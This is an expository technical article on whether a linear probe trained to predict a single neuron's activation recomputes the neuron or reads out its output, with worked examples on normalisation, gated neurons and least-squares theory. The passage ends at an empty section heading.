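# Comparing a Probe's Weights with the Input Weights of the Neuron It Predicts

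## Neurons, probes and the question behind the comparison

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. These numbers, called activations, change with every input. The layers multiply them by weights, which stay fixed after training. A probe is a small separate model that a researcher trains to predict something from the activations. This is usually a property of the input, such as whether a text is in German, but it can also be the activation of a single unit, or neuron, in the network. The researcher can then make an unusual check by comparing the probe's weights with the neuron's own. Similar weights may mean that the probe has learned the neuron's computation, and different weights may mean that it relies on the neuron's effects later in the network, but both inferences can be wrong.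 Researchers have published little on exactly this comparison, so most of the evidence comes from related work on the directions that probes learn and on the weights of neurons.

### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes in a vector, that is, an ordered list of numbers x, and returns one number, its activation a:

a = φ(w·x + b)

The vector w holds the neuron's input weights, one for each entry of x. The dot product w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. Adding a constant, the bias b, gives the pre-activation, w·x + b. The function φ is fixed and nonlinear. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

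In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) work through a case small enough to check by hand. The input is (0.2, 0.4, 0.6), the input weights are (0.34, −0.02, 1.01), and there is no bias. The pre-activation is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the activation is also 0.666. A second neuron in the same layer has the weights (−3.33, −4.50, −0.92). Its pre-activation on the same input is −3.018, so its activation is 0. The activation would also be 0 if the pre-activation were −0.1. The activation therefore carries less information than the pre-activation, which makes it harder to predict with a purely linear formula.

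Most of the recent work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or a piece of one). *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), following Elhage and colleagues (2021), treats the residual stream as a channel that all components share. Each component reads from the stream, computes something and writes the result back. In this field, "reading" just means multiplying by the vector, and "writing" means adding to it.

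The neurons are in the transformer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which alternate with attention layers, where information passes between tokens. An MLP layer consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinearity between them, and *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) defines a neuron as one coordinate of the vector in the middle. A neuron's input weights come from the first matrix, and its output weights come from the second. The neuron adds its output weight vector to the residual stream in an amount that depends on its activation. In *Weight Patching* (2026), this contribution is the activation times the output weight vector.

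Continuing the example with invented figures, let the neuron's output weights be (0, 2, −1). With an activation of 0.666, the neuron adds (0, 1.332, −0.666) to the residual stream, changing it from (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.2, 1.732, −0.066). The input weights determined how strongly the neuron responded and the output weights set the direction it wrote in, but the two vectors need not be similar. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined 12 language models and found neurons that write along a direction they read, neurons that write against it, and neurons that write along some other direction.

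Real models depart from the simple formula in two ways that bear on the comparison. An MLP layer usually receives a normalised copy of the residual stream, rescaled to a standard size, so x is strictly speaking this copy. And many recent models, among them OLMo, Llama and Gemma, use gated neurons, which have two weight vectors on the input side. In the variant called SwiGLU the activation is

a = Swish(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x)

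where Swish is a smoothed ReLU that dips a little below zero for weakly negative inputs. Gerstner and Schütze call both vectors reading weights, and report that in many neurons the two stand roughly at right angles. For such a neuron "the input weights" are not one direction at all, and a linear probe, which has a single weight vector, cannot coincide with both. The examples in this section keep to the plain neuron.

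### Probes for concepts and probes for neurons

Neuroscientists trained models to decode brain recordings before anyone did the same to artificial networks. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, cover both uses with one definition. The researcher presents a set of stimuli, records the activations they evoke, and trains a supervised model (one that learns from examples with known answers) to map the activations to some features of interest. In a linear probe the mapping is as plain as it can be:

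prediction = v·h + c

Here h is the vector of activations, v holds the probe's weights and c is a constant. Training adjusts v and c to make the predictions fit the known answers as closely as possible. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the linear probe to Alain and Bengio (2016) and still uses it as a baseline. It averages the probe's scores over all the tokens in a text to get one score per text.

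Probes usually predict a human concept. In Feucht and Bau's example, if a network represents the fact that a text is German, a probe on its activations should be able to tell German from other text with high accuracy. However, Ivanova and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible probe can recover a feature that the network never uses. They describe a related mistake with the neuroscience phrase "decoding from the retina", which means concluding that the retina recognises objects because a good enough decoder may find objects in its signals. Even if the German probe is accurate, its weights v give a direction in the activations, and the network has no reference vector for German to compare with v.

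A prediction head for a neuron is built in the same way but has a different target. The researcher picks a target neuron, runs the network on many inputs, and trains the head to predict that neuron's recorded activations. On a strict reading, this falls outside Ivanova and colleagues' definition, which requires features "defined independently from the system", because the target neuron is part of the system. Using a neuron as the target has two advantages. Nobody has to label data or argue over borderline cases, because the network produces the target values. Researchers can also inspect the function that computes those values, since w, b and φ are all in the network.

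When the head receives the same vector as the neuron, the target is by construction a function of the head's input, and a linear head lacks only the nonlinearity. Some success is therefore almost guaranteed, at least where the pre-activation is mostly positive. A researcher learns little from the accuracy score that most probing studies report, so the interesting result is the head's weight vector, v.

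Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, makes a related distinction between internal states that have an objective signal and those that don't. He trained language models to answer questions about their own internal states, such as which of a layer's specialised sub-networks (its "experts") the model had used for a given word. An observer with full access can check the answer, because the choice exists whether or not the model reports it. A probe for the valence of an action, roughly how good or bad it is for the model, has no such signal behind it. A neuron's activation does, like the choice of expert.

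*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) presents a method that is easy to confuse with this one. It also predicts a neuron with a linear function, but the function's inputs are human concepts, and the paper calls the method the inverse of linear probing. Because its weights apply to concepts and the neuron's input weights apply to activations, comparing the two directly makes no sense.

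### Link, duplicate or something else

The question about v came up in the comments on a 2024 LessWrong post, *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*. The post presented work from *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024), which trained networks to predict some of their own activations alongside an ordinary classification task. One commenter asked what the circuitry for self-prediction ends up looking like. There could be "a fairly direct link from a neuron being predicted to the prediction output", the circuitry could have "learned to duplicate what the original neuron is doing", presumably as an approximation, or the model could be doing something else. The same question applies to language models fine-tuned to report their own activations, which was the aim of *neuron-self-report* (eggsyntax, 2025).

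The following sections call the commenter's duplicate "recomputation" and the direct link "readout". In recomputation, the head predicts the neuron by applying the same function to the same inputs, without using the neuron's output. In readout, the head predicts the neuron by detecting the neuron's contribution to later activations.

Both are easy to build from the three-number example. One head sits before the point where the neuron writes, so it receives (0.2, 0.4, 0.6). With weights (0.34, −0.02, 1.01) followed by a ReLU, it returns 0.666. This is recomputation, so the head would still predict 0.666 if someone deleted the neuron from the network.

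Another head could read the stream after that point, where it is (0.2, 1.732, −0.066). If the second entry is always 0.4 across all the data before the neuron writes, the neuron's activation is exactly half the entry's new value, minus 0.2, which here is 0.866 − 0.2 = 0.666. The head's weights are then (0, 0.5, 0), with a constant of −0.2. They look nothing like the neuron's input weights because they select an entry the neuron writes to. If the neuron is deleted, the second entry falls back to 0.4 and the prediction falls to 0. Readout is simpler still if the head receives the MLP layer's activations directly, because these include the target neuron's activation. The head then needs a weight of 1 on that entry and 0 on all the others.

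The commenter's third possibility covers more than one case. In the example input, the third entry happens to be three times the first. Suppose this held for every input in the data. A head with the weights (3.37, −0.02, 0) would then return 0.674 − 0.008 = 0.666 here and would match the neuron's pre-activation on all the other inputs too, although it ignores the entry that the neuron weights most heavily. This is not recomputation by the definition above, because the head computes a different function, and its output differs from the pre-activation as soon as an input breaks the three-to-one ratio. But no test on the original data would reveal the difference. A head might also rely on other neurons that happen to fire on the same texts, and so use neither the target neuron's inputs nor its output.

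These possibilities can also occur together. Components add to the residual stream without overwriting it, so the vector read by a probe late in the network may contain both the neuron's inputs and its contribution. In the example, the first entry is still 0.2 after the neuron adds its output. Training will favour whatever mixture lowers the prediction error, and the parts of that mixture also overlap when a network stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

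This matters beyond single neurons because a model can report an internal state accurately without that state causing the report. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) treats causal dependence on the state as a requirement separate from accuracy and calls it grounding. His example of an ungrounded report is a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer only because its training included the phrase. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, argue that grounded reports are more likely to stay accurate in unfamiliar situations, where safety would most depend on them.

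A recomputing head is ungrounded by Lindsey's standard, however accurate it is. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) treats a shared proximal cause between a self-report and the behaviour it describes as evidence for grounding. A recomputing head might pass that looser test, because it works from the same inputs as the neuron. Hardly anyone would call the head introspective in either case, and *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) suggests that an efficient shortcut to one neuron's value is too low-level to count as introspection. The single neuron is an attractive case because its weights can be read directly. For language models that answer in sentences, Geiping thinks that distinguishing a parallel circuit from one that monitors the state would be as tenuous as the original question about introspection, so his definition of proprioception doesn't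 specify the pathway.

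## Which weight vectors to compare, and what a match is taken to show

Suppose a researcher trains a linear head to predict one neuron, finds that the head's weights resemble the neuron's input weights, and concludes that the head recomputes the neuron. The argument has four premises:

1. The head and the neuron read the same vector, in the same coordinates.
2. If the head computes the neuron's function, training gives it the neuron's weights.
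3. The similarity measure tells a functional match from a chance one.
4. The information that matters for the prediction lies along one direction.

Premise 2 matters most when the weights differ, because a mismatch is evidence against recomputation only if recomputation would have produced a match. Premise 1 is easy to violate without noticing, because a researcher can attach a head at several points in a network, and at some of them the neuron's input weights are the wrong vector to compare with.

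Resemblance here usually means cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

### Where the head reads

| The head reads | Weights expected under recomputation | Weights expected under readout |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own input | The neuron's input weights | None: the neuron has not written anything yet |
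| The activations of the layer that contains the neuron | None in these coordinates: the head does not receive the layer's input | A 1 at the neuron's entry and 0 everywhere else |
| The residual stream after the neuron has written | The input weights, if these are at right angles to the output weights | The output weights, if the rest of the stream does not vary along them |

A head on the later stream can also learn a mixture of the two vectors in its row.

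Premise 1 holds by construction at the neuron's own input. Readout is impossible there, so if the other premises also hold, a poor match means that the head predicts the neuron in some other way.

A head on the layer's activations has one weight per neuron in the layer. In the handwritten-digit networks of Premakumar and colleagues, a hidden neuron has 784 input weights, one per pixel, while the part of the head that predicts it has between 64 and 512 weights, depending on the size of the hidden layer. These two vectors have no cosine, because a cosine requires vectors with the same number of entries. The head's weights for a neuron should instead be compared with a vector that has a 1 in that neuron's position and 0s everywhere else. Stacked in order, these vectors form the identity matrix I, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged.

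*Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer* looks for this matrix. It writes the prediction error as ‖(W − I)a + b‖², where W holds the head's weights, a the layer's activations and b the head's biases. The error is zero when W = I and b = 0. During training W moved towards the identity, but W − I did not approach zero. A commenter found this odd because the output rows that predict activations are separate from the rows that classify the image, so a perfect identity should not hurt classification. The authors replied that the gradient depends on how the activations vary together, and that training settles in local optima. That reply would be weak for a frozen network, because a linear head with squared error has no inferior local optimum. But their network's activations kept changing while the head learned, so the reply may be right for their case. Either way, a W close to the identity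 is evidence of readout, and this comparison does not use the neurons' input weights.

Networks without a residual stream can require yet another comparison vector. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Premakumar and colleagues also had the head predict the values going into the last hidden layer. The head comes after that layer, so it has to recover these values from the layer's output. If the layer multiplies its input by a matrix A, the head needs weights that undo A, and these need not resemble the target's input weights, its output weights or a single 1.

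### Reading the stream after the neuron has written

Both recomputation and readout are possible only in the later residual stream, which makes it the natural place for a test between them. Leaving normalisation aside, call the neuron's input x, its activation a, its input weights w and its output weights u. The stream after the neuron is x + a·u, and a head with weights v returns

v·(x + a·u) = v·x + a(v·u)

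plus a constant. For readout, v·u should be 1 and v·x should stay constant. For recomputation, v·x should give the neuron's weighted input sum and v·u should be 0, so that the neuron's own contribution drops out.

In the three-number example, the neuron's input weights w are (0.34, −0.02, 1.01) and its output weights u are (0, 2, −1). The readout head's weights are (0, 0.5, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.89 with u and −0.02 with w, so the comparison gives the right answer. The match with u is imperfect because the neuron also writes to the third entry, but that entry varies for other reasons, so the head predicts better with a weight of zero there.

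Recomputation causes more trouble. A head that copied the input weights w would return 0.068 − 0.035 − 0.067, or about −0.033, although the neuron's activation is 0.666. The neuron's input and output weights have a cosine of −0.44, which is enough here for the neuron's output to cancel slightly more than all of what it detected. A head with the weights −20w would return 0.666 and be right on every input that activates the neuron, even though its cosine with the input weights is −1. But it wouldn't be recomputing the activation, because it depends on what the neuron has written and fails whenever the neuron is inactive. A head can ignore the neuron's output only if its weights are at right angles to the output weights u. Since w isn't in this example, a recomputing head would need some other vector that happens to agree with w on the data.

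Training may also produce a head that combines the two solutions. If one head recomputes the neuron accurately and another reads it out accurately, the average of their predictions is also accurate, and so is a single head with the average of their weights. The cosines of that head's weights with w and u would give some information about the proportions of the mixture, but neither would be close to 1.

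The later a head sits in the network, the more other components have changed the stream. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) measures how MLP layers damp what was written just before them. In gated models, most or all of this damping comes from neurons whose gates are nominally closed. These neurons still pass a little signal because Swish dips below zero. A head placed one layer later may therefore receive only a weakened trace of the target neuron, mixed with the next layer's response to it. Even if the head only reads out what the neuron wrote, its best weights need not equal the neuron's output weights.

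### Putting the weights in the same coordinates

Even a head at the right point in the network may receive its numbers in a different form from the neuron. Layer normalisation is the usual cause. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), write it as

LN(x) = (x − m)/s ⊙ γ + β

Here m is the mean of the entries of x, and s is their standard deviation, with a tiny constant added for stability. The model learns the vectors γ and β during training, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The neuron receives the result of the whole formula, but a researcher may well have saved the vector before the multiplication by γ.

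Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, and Stolfo and colleagues both handle this by folding γ and β into the neuron, which gives it the effective input weights w ⊙ γ and the effective bias b + w·β. With invented values of 3, 1 and 0.5 for γ, the example neuron's effective weights are (1.02, −0.02, 0.505). A head that had copied the neuron perfectly would have a cosine of 1 with these effective weights, but only 0.71 with the weights stored in the model file.

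Subtracting m also requires a correction. It leaves a vector whose entries sum to zero, so adding the same constant to every effective input weight doesn't change what the neuron computes. Both teams therefore subtract the mean from each neuron's effective input weights. They also subtract the mean from the output weights, because the next component to read the stream will normalise it again. Adding a constant to all the weights of a head that reads the centred vector also leaves its output unchanged, so those weights need the same mean subtraction before they are compared by cosine.

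Folding can't remove s, because s differs from token to token. A linear head on the raw stream can learn the right direction, but it can't divide by s. The easiest fix is to train the head on the normalised vector.

Some neurons act partly by changing s. Stolfo and colleagues study "entropy neurons" in the final layer, which regulate how confident the model's predictions are. These neurons write mostly in directions that barely affect the scores of individual words, but they lengthen the stream, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else in it. About 80% of their effect comes from this rescaling in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, compared with 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. The output weights of such a neuron don't describe how much the other entries shrink.

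Researchers often also standardise a probe's inputs, subtracting each entry's mean over the data and dividing by its standard deviation σᵢ. The head's weight must then be wᵢσᵢ to have the same effect as a weight wᵢ on the original entry. With standard deviations of 3, 1 and 0.5, the uncorrected cosine for the example neuron would again be 0.71, and dividing each of the head's weights by σᵢ brings it back to 1. More generally, if the neuron reads x and the head reads Tx, where T is a matrix, the head computes the neuron's weighted sum when Tᵀv = w, where Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns swapped. The vector to compare with w is therefore Tᵀv. This rule also covers later layers that carry the same information in a rotated or stretched form, but the researcher then has to estimate T from data.

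Token positions have to match as well, because a neuron's activation at a token is computed from that token's own residual stream. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. A head trained on the previous token's vector could predict this neuron very well by detecting the comma directly. The neuron depends on information that attention has carried over from the previous token, and that information may lie along quite a different direction. The weights would then differ for a reason unrelated to readout.

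In the experiments of Premakumar and colleagues, the network trains along with the head, so training can reduce the error by changing either the prediction or its target. A commenter on the LessWrong post described an extreme case in which the head always guesses zero and training shrinks the activations until the guess is nearly right. The head's weights then have no direction to compare with the neuron's. In less extreme cases, the researcher should use the neuron's final weights, because its earlier weights, or those of a network that never had a head, define a different function. A good match doesn't show whether training moved the head towards the neuron or the neuron towards the head. Premakumar and colleagues removed the prediction outputs before measuring network complexity, so those measurements can't show which happened.

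### Neurons with two input vectors

All of this assumes one vector of input weights, but a gated neuron has two. SwiGLU is the most widely used gated design, according to *Prox* (2026), and Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral all use it. The names of the two vectors vary between papers, which makes them easy to confuse. *Prox* calls the matrix of linear input weights the "up projection", while *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) calls it W_in.

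Because a gated neuron multiplies two weighted sums, the direction in which its activation rises fastest depends on the input. Let w_gate be (1, 0) and w_in be (0, 1), and replace Swish with ReLU to simplify the arithmetic. At the input (2, 1), the activation is 2 and rises fastest along (1, 2). At (1, 2), the activation is also 2, but it rises fastest along (2, 1). At (2, −1), the activation is −2 and the direction is (−1, 2), so a stronger gate signal lowers the activation. At (−1, 2), the gate is closed and small changes have no effect. A linear head has only one weight vector for all these cases, and that vector depends on which cases are common in the data.

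For this reason, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) sort a neuron's activity by the signs of its two sums in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons. They report that the four sign combinations sometimes have quite different functions. A head trained mostly on one combination might match the neuron well there and predict it badly on the others.

Low cosines with both input vectors can also be misleading. In their earlier study, Gerstner and Schütze describe neurons that use two nearly perpendicular vectors to detect the same concept, which they call double checking. With the vectors above, if the concept lies along (1, 1), a head pointing in that direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with each input vector, although it lies entirely in the plane they span. For gated neurons, a researcher should report both cosines and how much of the head's vector lies in that plane. The sign of the cosine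 with w_gate is uninformative by itself, because flipping the signs of w_in and u reverses the neuron's activation, and hence the head that predicts it, without changing the neuron's effect on the network.

### Neurons that write where they read

If a neuron's output weights point the same way as its input weights, a head on the later stream will resemble the input weights whether it recomputes the neuron or reads it out. A pure readout head that exactly matches the output weights has the same cosine with the input weights as the output weights do. If that cosine is 0.5, a researcher might easily mistake the readout for partial copying.

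How often this happens depends on the model and the layer. In the 12 gated models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the median cosine between linear input weights and output weights was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all neurons had output weights with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5 with the linear input weights, the gate weights or both. In layers 7 to 11, the share was 50%. Of that 25%, more than 80% had output weights that resembled the linear input weights but not the gate weights. A readout head would therefore have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5 with the linear input weights for about a fifth of the model's neurons. Many neurons below the threshold also had somewhat positive or negative cosines. However, the linear input and output weights almost never coincided, so the hypotheses rarely predict exactly the same thing.

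Results differ for older models without gates. Gurnee and colleagues found that the cosines between neurons' input and output weights stay within about ±0.8 in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M. *Closed Gates Leak* reports the most recent figures, which are medians of −0.362 for Pythia-160M, −0.096 for GPT-2 and −0.102 for GPT-2 medium. The typical neuron's input and output weights are therefore close to perpendicular, as a clean test requires, in the two GPT-2 models but not in Pythia-160M.

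Gurnee and colleagues list among their unexplained results that almost all the neurons that are active on a very large share of tokens have input and output weights in nearly opposite directions. A linear head should find these neurons easiest to predict, because a neuron that is nearly always active behaves almost like a linear function. The sign of the cosine can't be used to tell recomputation (positive) from readout (negative) here. For a ReLU neuron that is always active and has no bias, the later stream's dot product with w is the activation times 1 + w·u. If the neuron cancels only part of what it detected, a head along w needs a positive multiple of w. If it cancels more than all of it, the head needs a negative multiple, as in the example with −20w. The sign therefore depends on how strongly the neuron writes, and the head uses the neuron's input and output together in both cases.

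For neurons with a moderate input–output cosine, call it ρ, a researcher can try to separate the two contributions. Scale w and u to length 1 and suppose that the head's vector, also of length 1, is a mixture of them. If the head's cosine is c_in with the input weights and c_out with the output weights, the share of the input weights in the mixture is

(c_in − ρ·c_out) / (1 − ρ²)

For the readout head with ρ = 0.5, c_in = 0.5 and c_out = 1, the formula gives 0, as it should. As ρ approaches 1 or −1, the denominator approaches zero, which magnifies errors in c_in. At ρ = 0.8, an error of 0.05 in c_in already becomes an error of about 0.14 in the result.

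The formula can also fail at moderate values of ρ, because real heads contain more than these two vectors. For the readout head (0, 0.5, 0) it gives 0.47, although that head does not use the neuron's input. The head's third entry is zero, while w is positive there and u is negative, so the formula can fit the zero only by adding some of w to cancel u. When ρ is far from zero, it is safer to move the head to the neuron's own input, where readout is impossible, or to choose a different neuron.

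## When training gives a head the neuron's weights

Training compares a head's predictions with the recorded values but doesn't compare its weights with the neuron's, so premise 2 holds only if the neuron's weights, or a multiple of them, give a lower error than any other weights. This depends on exactly what the head predicts, how the inputs vary, and the training method. To avoid questions about premise 1, this section assumes that the head reads the neuron's input in the neuron's own coordinates.

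### Predicting the pre-activation

The easiest target is the pre-activation, z = w·x + b. Suppose the researcher trains the head by least squares, which means minimising the average squared error. The best weights then have a standard formula, which Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, use to approximate whole MLP layers:

v = Σ⁻¹ Cov(x, target)

Cov(x, target) lists how strongly each input entry varies with the target. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each input entry varies over the data and how the entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, keeps an entry from getting weight just because it rises and falls with other entries that predict the target.

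When the target is z, Cov(x, z) = Σw, because the bias doesn't vary. The head's weights are then Σ⁻¹Σw = w, and its constant is b. This is true for any distribution of inputs. Because the target contains no noise, 769 suitable inputs are enough to determine a head's 768 weights and its constant.

The result requires Σ to have an inverse, or "full rank", which means that the inputs vary at least a little in every direction. The earlier example in which the third entry is always three times the first breaks this condition. Because 3x₁ − x₃ is always zero in that example, adding any multiple of (3, 0, −1) to the head's weights leaves every prediction unchanged. Adding 1.01 times that vector to the neuron's weights, (0.34, −0.02, 1.01), gives the example's alternative head, (3.37, −0.02, 0), whose cosine with the neuron's weights is only 0.32. Layer normalisation also breaks the condition, but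 subtracting each weight vector's mean, as before, deals with that case.

### Predicting the activation

Most researchers will want to predict the activation, φ(z), and a linear head can't reproduce the bend in φ. It would be natural to expect the bend to distort the head's weights. If the inputs follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, it doesn't, because of a result called Stein's lemma:

Cov(x, φ(z)) = E[φ′(z)] Cov(x, z)

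E stands for the average over the inputs and φ′ for the slope of φ. Putting this into the least-squares formula gives

v = Σ⁻¹ E[φ′(z)] Σw = E[φ′(w·x + b)] w

The head's weights are the neuron's weights, w, multiplied by a single number, so the nonlinearity changes their length but not the line they lie on. For a ReLU neuron, the slope is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't, and the number is the share of inputs that activate the neuron. If 2% of inputs activate it, the head's weights are 0.02w and their cosine with w is 1.

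That head would still predict poorly, despite its perfect cosine. With Gaussian inputs, it explains about 8% of the variance in the neuron's activation, compared with 73% for a neuron that fires half the time. *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models* (2016) proves that linear regression converges on the right direction when the inputs are Gaussian. Convergence can take a lot of data, though, because the part of the activation that the head can't explain acts like noise during training. If the 2% neuron has 768 uncorrelated inputs with equal variances, a head trained on 10,000 examples would have an expected cosine of roughly 0.73 with w, and a million examples would bring it above 0.99. A researcher who used the smaller sample might wrongly attribute the mismatch to a different computation.

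The multiplier can also be negative. GPT-2 uses a nonlinearity called GELU, a smoothed ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs and then rises back towards zero as they become more negative. Its slope is negative in that far part of the dip. If a neuron's pre-activation averages −2 with a standard deviation of 1, the multiplier is about −0.025, so the head's cosine with w is −1. If the average is about −1.7 with the same standard deviation, the multiplier is zero, so the best linear head has all-zero weights and no direction. Thrampoulidis and Rawat (2017), in *Lifting high-dimensional nonlinear models with Gaussian regressors*, point out that least squares fails whenever this multiplier is zero, as it is for every even function, such as z², when z has a mean of zero. The multiplier is always positive for a ReLU neuron that ever fires, because ReLU's slope is never negative.

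Statisticians knew this long before anyone probed a transformer. *Scaled Least Squares Estimator for GLMs in Large-Scale Problems* (Erdogdu, Bayati and Dicker, 2016) traces the idea to Fisher, who noted it in the 1930s for logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, and credits the general version to Brillinger (1982). Brillinger showed that if the inputs are Gaussian and the expected output depends on them only through one weighted sum, least squares recovers the weights of that sum up to a constant. A plain neuron meets the second condition by definition.

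Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, relaxed the Gaussian condition and extended the result beyond squared error. They also assume that the output depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum, w·x, plus random error. Their other conditions are:

1. The loss is convex in the head's output, so averaging two predictions never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses.
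2. The expected loss has a proper minimiser, so training has somewhere to settle.
3. For any weighted sum of the inputs, its average among inputs that share the same w·x is a linear function of w·x.

We can replace each of a linear head's predictions with the head's average prediction over all inputs that have the same w·x. The neuron's activation is identical for all of those inputs, so by condition 1 the replacement can't raise the expected loss. By condition 3, the averaged predictions are a linear function of w·x, so a head with weights along w could have made them. Therefore, no linear head can have a lower expected loss than the best head with weights along w.

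A common design violates condition 2: the researcher trains the head by logistic regression to predict only whether a ReLU neuron is active. The neuron is active exactly when w·x + b is above zero, so a linear head can separate the two classes perfectly. Once it does, scaling up all its weights always lowers the loss further, so no finite weights minimize it. In a limited sample, many weight directions separate the examples, and training may lead to one that differs from w.

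### Gated neurons

A gated neuron depends on two weighted sums, so Li and Duan's result doesn't cover it. Stein's lemma has a version for functions of several variables that does, and Belrose and Rigg extend their formulas to gated layers. Write g for the gate sum, w_gate·x, and q for the linear sum, w_in·x. The activation is φ(g)·q, and with Gaussian inputs the best linear head is

v = E[φ′(g)·q] w_gate + E[φ(g)] w_in

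This vector lies in the plane of the two input vectors, so that plane is the right thing to compare it with. Its position in the plane depends on the data. In the earlier example, w_gate = (1, 0), w_in = (0, 1) and the gate is a ReLU. If the two inputs are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and means of 0 and m respectively, the head's weights are (0.5m, 0.40).

If m is 1, the head has a cosine of 0.78 with the gate weights and 0.62 with the linear input weights. If m is 0, its cosine with the gate weights is 0, although the gate determines whether the neuron responds. If m is −1, its cosine with the gate weights is −0.78. The three heads are quite different, even though each is the best possible linear head for the same neuron on its data.

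Correlation between the two sums also gives the head a component along the gate weights. If both means are 0 and the correlation is 0.8, the head is proportional to (0.8, 1), with cosines of 0.62 and 0.78. A head trained on one of Gerstner and Schütze's double-checking neurons should therefore have components along both vectors.

### When the inputs are not Gaussian

For plain neurons, the head's weights can point in a different direction from the neuron's input weights if the inputs aren't Gaussian. Let x₁ be 1 or −1 with equal chance. Let x₂ be 4 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, independently of x₁. The target neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so its input weights are (1, 1).

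| x₁ | x₂ | Probability | Activation | Head's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.1 |
| −1 | 4 | 0.05 | 2 | 2.9 |

Because the inputs are independent, least squares sets each weight to the input's covariance with the activation divided by the input's variance. This gives 0.1/1 = 0.10 for x₁ and 1.08/1.44 = 0.75 for x₂. The head explains 90% of the variance in the activation, but the cosine between (0.10, 0.75) and (1, 1) is only 0.79.

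Changing x₁ by one unit changes the activation by one unit only in the 10% of cases in which x₂ is 4, an average of 0.1 per unit. Raising x₂ from 0 to 4 raises the average activation from 0 to 3, or 0.75 per unit. Gaussian inputs would give both weights the same multiplier, but these inputs fail Li and Duan's third condition. As x₁ + x₂ goes through its possible values, −1, 1, 3 and 5, the average of x₁ alternates between −1 and 1 instead of following a straight line.

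Real activations aren't exactly Gaussian either, so the likely size of the distortion matters. Condition 3 holds exactly in every direction only for elliptical distributions, as *On conditional moments of high-dimensional random vectors given lower-dimensional projections* (2014) notes. These distributions, which include the Gaussian, have contours of equal probability that are ellipses or their higher-dimensional equivalents. But when the inputs have many dimensions, the condition nearly holds for most directions under fairly mild assumptions. Leeb (2013), in *On the conditional distributions of low-dimensional projections from high-dimensional data*, attributes this result to Hall and Li (1993) and adds a matching one for the spread around the average. *The linearity condition and adaptive estimation in single-index regressions* (2010) cites a related finding by Diaconis and Freedman (1984)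 that most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look close to normal.

Erdogdu and colleagues use a different method to get a similar result for generalised linear models, which pass a weighted sum through a fixed function, much as a neuron does. They show that these models' weights are approximately proportional to the least-squares weights even when the inputs aren't Gaussian, and that the error in each weight shrinks as the number of inputs grows. On the Higgs dataset, with 11 million examples and 29 inputs, their rescaled least-squares weights gave a test error of 22.40%, against 22.38% for the standard method. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the weights were similar, because two heads can predict almost equally well with quite different weights.

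A bigger reason for caution is that the theorems apply to most directions picked at random, while a neuron's input weights come from training. If a neuron detects something specific, its weights probably point in one of the directions the theorems leave out, where the data are far from Gaussian. For example, Gurnee and colleagues' comma-detecting neuron presumably splits its inputs into two clusters.

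What happens with clusters can be worked out from the least-squares formula. Suppose the neuron acts like a switch, with about the same activation everywhere in one cluster and an activation of zero in the other. If the clusters have average inputs μ₁ and μ₀, the head's weights are proportional to

Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The neuron's input weights don't appear in this formula, so any neuron that separated the same two clusters would give the same head. In the two-input example, the clusters are the cases with x₂ = 4 and those with x₂ = 0. The difference between their averages is (0, 4), and the head's weights have a cosine of 0.99 with it. So for a neuron that behaves like a switch, a mismatch between its weights and the head's is weak evidence about whether they compute the same thing. A match is more interesting, but it may only mean that the network's training gave the neuron the direction that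 best separates the clusters.

The simplest remedy is to predict the pre-activation, which gives the weights (1, 1) exactly in the example. Another option for ReLU neurons is to train only on the inputs that activate the neuron, because the neuron is exactly linear on those. Least squares then recovers w for any distribution, as long as the active inputs vary in every direction. In the example, x₂ is always 4 when the neuron fires, so the head learns the right weight for x₁, but a change in its constant can offset any change in its weight for x₂.

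Putting a ReLU on the head also helps, but it doesn't guarantee unique weights. The weights (1, 1) with a constant of −1 and the weights (1, 1.25) with a constant of −2 both reproduce all four activations. In this example the two weight vectors happen to be similar, with a cosine of 0.99.

### Penalties on the weights and directions without variance

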